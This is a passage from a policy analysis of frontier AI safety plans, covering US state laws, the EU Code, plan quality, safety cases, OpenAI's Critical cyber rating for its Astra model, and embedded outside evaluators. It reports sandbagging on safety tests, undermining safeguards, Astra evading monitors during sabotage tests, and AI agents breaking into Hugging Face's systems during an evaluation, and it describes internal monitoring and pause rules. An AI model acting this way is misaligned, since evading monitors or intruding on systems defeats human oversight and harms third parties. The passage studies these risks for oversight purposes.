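The European deadline is five days because the incident was a serious cyberattack. The company would have ten days if the incident had involved a death but no cyberattack, and two if it had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If the model were still out of control in the hospital's network and other patients were in imminent danger, all three state laws would also require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on 4 April.

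California has the longest deadline, though it was the first state to act. The state reports contain little beyond the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. The company may add to them later but doesn't have to. Under the Code, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It then has 60 days to send a final report that analyses the cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed.

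All three states could accept a federal report instead of a state one if their officials designate an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would let such a rule replace its entire Act, but only if the rule also required independent audits.

### Having a plan, describing it truthfully and following it

Under each of the three state laws, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that has no safety plan, misleads people about its plan, or publishes an honest plan and then ignores it.

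A company must publish a safety plan and follow it. If it departs from the plan, it is liable even if it told no lies and nobody was hurt. It is also liable for any materially false or misleading statement about following the plan, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable.

For example, if a company's plan promises outside testing before every release and the company skips the testing, it has committed a violation. If it then publishes a report claiming that it followed the plan, it has committed a second one.

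Only the attorney general can bring these cases. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. None of the three laws specifies how to count violations of a plan, so a court may have to decide whether a breach that lasts 100 days is one violation or 100. New York and Illinois do specify a daily fine, of $1,000, for a missing ownership statement.

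In the EU, breaking a safety plan isn't an offence in itself. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, for example by failing to reduce systemic risks, or that gives misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A broken plan would be good evidence that the company hadn't managed its risks, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act. Following the Code gives companies only limited protection, because it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The Act has no counterpart to the states' ban on misleading the public about a plan.

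European fines can be far larger. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Commission can also require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the state laws gives officials these powers.

The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions. If a company offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. This power is the closest European equivalent to the American rule that a company must keep its own promises.

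### How good does the plan have to be?

A plan can be weak and still satisfy California's law. Suppose a company promises to strengthen its safeguards only when a model can design a pandemic virus without any human help, and to rely until then on a filter that blocks obvious requests. The plan includes a threshold and a safeguard, as the law requires. If it also covers the other required topics, and the company publishes and follows it, the attorney general has little basis to sue, although leaving out thresholds altogether would provide one.

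The three states therefore set minimum requirements for what a plan must discuss, but not for how much safety it must provide. New York's wording is slightly stronger because a plan there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. That difference might help New York act against a vague plan. New York's new office can also demand more reporting, but the law does not clearly let it order a company to adopt a stricter threshold.

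Illinois's auditors will check only compliance, meaning whether the developer has met the law's requirements and done what its plan promises. No state requires an adequacy check, which would judge whether the plan is good enough.

The European Code requires each signatory to assess whether its own safety plan is adequate for its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. The signatory must do this at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on the plan. The Code also requires plans to be "state-of-the-art", so a plan that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2028.

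Even the Code sets no figure for acceptable risk. A company can describe a risk as "moderate" without attaching a probability, and it writes its own criteria for whether that risk is acceptable. But the AI Office sees the company's full reasoning and doesn't have to agree with it. If the Office finds that a model still poses a serious systemic risk, it can demand stronger safeguards, even if the company has followed its own plan exactly.

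## What should a good safety plan contain?

An outsider who reads a safety plan and a new model's test results should be able to work out what the company has to do. The laws mostly let developers decide how closely their plans meet this standard, so the plans themselves are the best guide to current practice.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, proposed these plans in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looks for nine elements in the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The table gives a weak and a strong version of each part, with METR's count where it made one.

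| Part | Plans with it, out of 12 | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways harm could occur | 12 | A list of worries | The steps that lead from the model to the harm |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | "Dangerous" abilities | A stated ability, user and point of comparison |
| Evaluations | 9 set a schedule; 7 aim to draw out full ability | One round of tests before release | Hard tests during training, before internal use and after release |
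| Safeguards | 12 | A list of possible measures | Measures for each threshold, with a pass mark for each |
| Security of the weights | 11 | "Appropriate" security | The strongest attacker the company intends to keep out |
| Conditions for halting | 9 for release; 8 for development | The company may pause | What triggers a halt, what stops, and what allows a restart |
| Internal deployment | Not counted | Checks only before public release | Checks before staff use the model |
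| Incident response | Not counted | A promise to investigate | Time limits, and staff with the power to shut a model down |
| Responsible officer | 12 have some form of oversight | A committee that advises | A named person who can block a release |
| Changes to the plan | 12 | Updates at any time | Public reasons before a change takes effect |

The plans from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements, while Cohere's had four. METR gave a company credit for any coverage of an element, so a plan with all nine isn't necessarily good.

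### Which harms, and how much help is too much?

A good safety plan starts with threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. A useful threat model identifies the attacker, what they already know, and the steps where they would normally fail, so that testers can check whether the AI gets them past those steps. "Cyber risk" alone is too vague to test for. METR found that the most common threat models were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, which could speed up AI progress.

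The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 500 people would fall short of that, although California's definition of a catastrophe requires only a tenth as many deaths. OpenAI also guards against smaller harms, but it set its thresholds with the larger ones in mind.

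Requiring that a danger be measurable can lower the priority of abilities that are hard to measure, even when they make every other measurement less reliable. In 2025 OpenAI put two such abilities on a secondary list for further research: underperforming in safety tests on purpose, and undermining safeguards.

A capability threshold also needs a point of comparison. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because gains accumulate across models. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.5. After five models, the chance is about 15%. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would see a 1.5-fold increase each time, and might never find that a model had crossed its threshold.

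### Testing early and hard enough

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and somebody may find a way around the refusal. Testers therefore need a version that rarely refuses, the strongest settings, and the tools that a capable attacker would use. Only seven of the twelve plans aimed to draw out a model's full ability this way. OpenAI treats the results of such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

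Under its safety plan, OpenAI runs cheap automated tests on every model the plan covers and decides beforehand what score suggests that a model has reached a threshold. If the result is unclear, experts can investigate more deeply, for example through laboratory studies. This approach makes sense for a company that releases models often, provided that the automated tests are hard enough. A plan should therefore require new tests when a model gets close to full marks on the old ones.

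The testing schedule should start before release, because a model can be stolen or cause harm during training. It should also leave a margin, so that a model that passes today doesn't cross the threshold a month later when a user connects it to better software.

### Safeguards and the security of the weights

Under OpenAI's plan, staff must write a report before releasing a model that has reached the High threshold. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those work, and estimates the remaining risk. The plan's weakness is that OpenAI didn't state in advance how well the safeguards had to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called the plan clearly better than the previous version, but not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

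OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including automated filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. A reader of the plan still can't tell whether 91.5% was a pass, or whether 85% would have been.

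None of these layers helps once a thief has copied the weights, so security has to be ready when the company creates the model, which may be months before release. A good plan specifies which attackers its security should stop, because a promise of "strong" security could mean any level of protection. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for this purpose, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

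### Stopping, and what happens inside the company

Four of the twelve plans, those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, had no conditions for halting development. Halting a release is easier to promise because it delays income from one model, while halting development can delay every later model too.

A plan also has to specify which activities a halt would stop, because a company does many things with a model at once. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and smaller experiments that continued throughout. That mixture may have been sensible, but if a plan includes only the word "halt", the company can decide afterwards which of these activities it covered.

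The pause followed a cybersecurity evaluation in July during which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer was using the model. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use and its most advanced training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI then extended the monitoring and set time limits. Detectors inspect activity inside the model and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These limits are a good model for the incident section of a plan because they make pausing the default, so staff don't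 need to prove that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI also began requiring models to pass alignment tests, which check whether they behave as intended, before staff could use them. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. A plan that relies on monitoring should include regular attempts to defeat the monitors and a rule for what happens when those attempts succeed.

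By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. This is a better structure for a plan than a single checkpoint at release.

### Who decides, and who can rewrite the plan

All twelve plans include some form of oversight, but it can be very weak. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Anthropic's policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to approve the release of any model that called for stronger safeguards, as did the chief executive. A named officer is easier to hold to account than a committee, but is a much weaker check if they also run the team that wants to release the model, or can lose the job for refusing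 approval.

Rules for changing the plan matter because a company is most likely to want a weaker plan when a valuable model is about to violate the current one. A strong rule would keep the old thresholds in force for any model already in testing. Plans do have to change, and some changes add precautions. In April 2026, for example, Google DeepMind added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, to the plan it had revised in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

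OpenAI's plan also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is partly reasonable, because if criminals can use an unprotected model, a second company prevents little harm by protecting its own. But such a clause lets the least careful company with a powerful model determine how far the others can lower their safeguards.

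### How the published plans score

Lily Stelling and three colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' plans in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises that work.

The plans scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so about half of what the graders wanted wasn't in any plan. In SaferAI's separate ratings of July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

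Stelling and her colleagues found three gaps in nearly every plan. Companies didn't state as a number how much risk they would accept, didn't specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and didn't search systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of. METR found that eight plans did have conditions for halting development, but it was checking whether a plan covered the subject, whereas SaferAI judged how well.

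The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had a panel of experts grade companies more broadly for its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its preparations to keep very advanced AI under control.

These grades depend on the graders' choice of criteria and mostly rate documents, so a company with a thin plan could be safer than one with a detailed plan if it is more careful. Still, the missing limit on acceptable risk is a serious gap. If a company hasn't decided how much risk is too much, its staff can complete every test and report and still have nothing to compare the results with.

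### From a plan to an argument

A company can follow a complete safety plan, setting its thresholds, running its tests and applying its safeguards exactly as promised, and still not have shown why anyone should believe that its model is safe enough.

A safety case is supposed to answer that. The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles already require one, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain how the method could work for frontier models. A safety plan applies to the whole company, while a safety case applies to one system in one setting. It has four components:

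- The objective defines "safe enough".
- The argument breaks that objective down into smaller claims which, if true, would show that the developer has met it.
- The evidence supports each claim.
- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds.

The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against release.

In one illustrative safety case, the objective is a chance of less than 1 in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event rests on a set of red lines, such as a level of skill with biological weapons, and on test results showing that the model hasn't crossed any of them. The case allows for a year of improvements in the tools people connect to the model. After that, the developer has to write a new case.

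A safety case requires the developer to justify the plan as well as follow it. In the illustration, the developer would have to explain why those red lines are in the right places and why a model below all of them couldn't kill 1,000 people, which many plans assume without explanation.

No developer could establish a figure like 1 in 10 million from experience, because the rule of three implies that this would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. The figure has to come from an argument, which may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. If a developer is 95% sure that its argument is sound, the 5% chance of a mistake is 500,000 times as large as the risk it calculated. A reviewer should therefore spend more time looking for flaws in the argument than checking the arithmetic.

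Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries say safety cases create false confidence. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They warn that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models.

Developers have since tried parts of the method. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. In August 2026 Anthropic made a small safety case whose conclusion depended on a stated condition. It said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

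In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold

Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model is safe because it isn't good enough at cyberattacks. Less than two years later, OpenAI could no longer make that argument about its newest model.

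Under OpenAI's plan, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. When OpenAI published this version of the plan in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical threshold as extremely high.

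On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company reported that Astra had scored 100% on a public test of attack skills. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on flaws made public more recently, where it far outperformed its predecessor. When experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

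Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, though a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have pointed to the top-category result or argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems.

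The strongest outside evidence came later, from a test close to the second condition. The UK government's AI Security Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version of the model, broke into the network without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

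Twelve runs is a small sample, but if the true success rate were 78%, all 12 would succeed only 5% of the time, so the rate is probably higher. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards. That is the right way to measure capability, though it doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), repeats that warning. The network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating, which seems right. The head start and the lack of defenders weaken the evidence about attacks on real companies more than they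 weaken the case for precautions.

Under the plan, a Critical rating means OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as at release.

The plan didn't contain that Critical standard. It gave examples of safeguards for models at the High threshold, and OpenAI expected to update the plan before any model reached Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, 11 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI was already holding back the model when it worked out the new requirements, which included stricter isolation, monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and limits on who could use its most advanced cyber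 abilities. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

The threshold worked because it gave staff a reason to stop and look. The next step was weaker, because a company that writes the standard after building the model knows which standard the model can pass. A better plan would specify the safeguards for the next threshold before any model approaches it, or require a halt until someone outside the company has reviewed the new standard.

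### How exact should a threshold be?

Exact thresholds make it harder for a company to talk itself into releasing a model. If the plan requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60% on a named test, anyone who knows the score can tell whether the company must add them. METR notes that xAI and Magic relied heavily on such thresholds.

Tests go out of date as models improve. Astra got full marks on a public test, and Zero Energy was solved the first time the institute tried these models on it. A fixed score can also be too strict if a model has memorised the answers, or too lax if it has learned to do the dangerous task in a way the test doesn't cover. Microsoft defined its thresholds in words because it thought the science was too immature for numbers. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that very specific promises may not suit future models, and that safety cases could support a broader promise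 to keep the risk acceptable.

Relying on judgement is also risky, because the people exercising it usually want to release the model. OpenAI's plan combines scores and judgement. A score triggers a review, and the advisory group then weighs everything it knows. This would be safer if staff could apply stronger safeguards than the score required but needed outside agreement to apply weaker ones. Treating a model as dangerous when the company can't rule out that it is, as OpenAI first did with Astra and Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, has a similar effect.

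### How much should the public see?

Publishing everything would be dangerous, because a full set of biology test questions could help someone plan an attack, and a precise description of a filter helps people get around it. Details of training methods are also valuable to competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property.

Much of the information outsiders need is less sensitive. A company can publish its threshold, the pass mark, the result, the name of the person who approved the release, and any disagreement among the reviewers without revealing the test questions. OpenAI has already disclosed the cost of its monitoring, the share of trick requests that its model refuses, and the fact that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors. Publishing a pass mark seems no more dangerous than publishing any of these.

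A plan can specify who sees which information. The public might get the thresholds and results, while a regulator or an independent reviewer also sees the test questions and the details of the safeguards. The company should also have to explain each redaction to someone who can read the redacted text, because it could cite security to hide a poor result.

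## Who checks that a developer keeps to its plan?

A checker can assess whether a developer follows its safety plan or whether the plan is good enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would write both checks into federal law. A compliance check compares the developer's conduct with its published plan, so ARI would let accredited private firms do some of these checks once enough of them exist. An adequacy check compares the plan with minimum federal standards and helps shape the next version of those standards. ARI regards judging adequacy as a public policy decision that the government should never delegate.

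Suppose a developer promises to give every new model a 200-question biology test before release, and to add stronger safeguards if the model gets more than 90% right. The next model gets 85%, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. A compliance checker would confirm that the company ran the test, marked it correctly and acted on the result. An adequacy checker would ask why the company chose 90%. If experienced virologists average 60% on the same questions, a model that scores 85% may already be able to help an amateur, and the plan is too weak even though the company followed it.

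A company that promises weekly tests but runs them every ten days has broken its plan, yet it may well be safer than a rival that promised one test a year and ran it. If companies face consequences only for breaking their plans, the easiest way to comply is to promise very little.

ARI wants checkers to both test the models and inspect the company. Tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and nobody responded, while an inspection can show that the company never ran a test its plan required.

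### The board and the staff

The possible checkers differ in what they can see and in how much control the developer has over them:

| Checker | Who chooses and pays | What the checker sees | Who can hold back the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and safety staff | The company | Potentially everything | The company |
| Whistleblowers | The company employs them | Whatever their work shows them | Nobody, if the law protects the report |
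| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | Evidence of compliance with the law and the plan | The developer can redact |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic can redact set categories |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chose them; at least two take no payment | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
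| Government bank examiners | The government chooses; fees on banks often pay | Any of the bank's records | The government keeps most findings secret |

Directors have the right to see almost anything in their company, but they learn most of what they know from its managers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. Even so, after this episode it's hard to imagine a board overruling a popular chief executive about a missed safety test.

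Employees are often the first to notice a broken promise, as some were with GM's ignition switch. California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

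This protection does not cover contractors, or engineers who have no safety duties. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but it is little help to an engineer who thinks a legal plan is too weak.

Developers can also use contracts to keep staff quiet. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop the employees it covers from making protected reports.

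### Auditors for hire

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required outside audits, but SB 53 left them out. Senator Wiener, who wrote both, said in February 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits check only whether a developer complies with its plan, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Officials receive the same redacted audit report as the public, so they can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

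California has passed two laws that could help create a supply of auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check AI systems against state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

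SB 813 covers safety and risk, which could allow a check on whether a developer's plan is adequate, while AB 1405 is about compliance. But a register of good auditors doesn't require a developer to hire one. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, but this is still only a proposal.

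### What happens when the company pays

An auditor that hopes to be rehired by a company has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. One scandal can't show how common lenient auditing is, or whether changing who pays auditors would fix it.

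Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

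Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the sites. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest people. The factories also polluted less in response to the better audits, with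 the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

This is strong evidence that the payment system matters. However, the experiment introduced random assignment together with a fixed fee, repeat measurements and a bonus, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment as policy.

ARI would borrow several of these ideas. Developers would pay audit fees into a fund that the regulator runs, and auditors would rotate. At first the government would do all the checking. If a mature market of auditors emerged, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

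ARI also wants to cap the share of an auditor's income that can come from any one developer. Because there are so few developers, a low cap would shut out specialist auditors. A specialist that audits only five companies must get at least 20% of its income from one of them, so a cap below 20% would leave the work to large firms with other business. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

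The repeat measurements, in which an engineer puts a second probe into a chimney, would also be hard to copy, because nobody can measure whether a company's security was "appropriate". A second auditor could rerun a test with a stated pass mark, which is another reason to prefer plans that contain such tests.

### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, most outside testers examined a finished model shortly before its release, which leaves out much of what a safety plan now covers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors all its models or how it responds when a monitor flags a problem. Apollo therefore wants evaluators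 to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to do the work itself, but it is right that pre-release tests leave these gaps.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October 2026 that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

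METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can't veto it. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories it defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

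The first big report from inside Anthropic had looser terms, which let the company redact any information that wasn't already public. METR was studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

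A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give them the missing information. White (2026) accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Parliament therefore has to trust METR's conclusions, much as it would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's. METR deserves more trust because it doesn't sell AI models, but nobody outside can check its reasoning.

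Companies don't always redact so much. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no redactions mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The speed of a company's research is probably a more valuable secret than its models' bad behaviour.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

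METR avoids one of the problems in Gujarat because it takes no payment for this work, only access and free use of the models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). But it still depends on developers for the access it needs, and Anthropic chose METR. METR has been frank about such limits, saying in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

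Accenture, a consulting company, will also embed evaluators at Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less reason than METR to publish bad news about the product. Anthropic admits there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support it.

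### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular task.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training, which is closer to consulting than to checking. None of these tasks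 covers OpenAI's whole safety plan. Even if all of them were done perfectly, they wouldn't show the public whether OpenAI had kept its promises on biological weapons or the security of its model weights.

Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it says outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's:

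- OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

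Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors will hear about a dangerous internal model from someone other than management. This is the most serious gap in the agreement: the public won't hear about such a model, and the state laws don't require a public report on it either.

Apollo faces a different restriction. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

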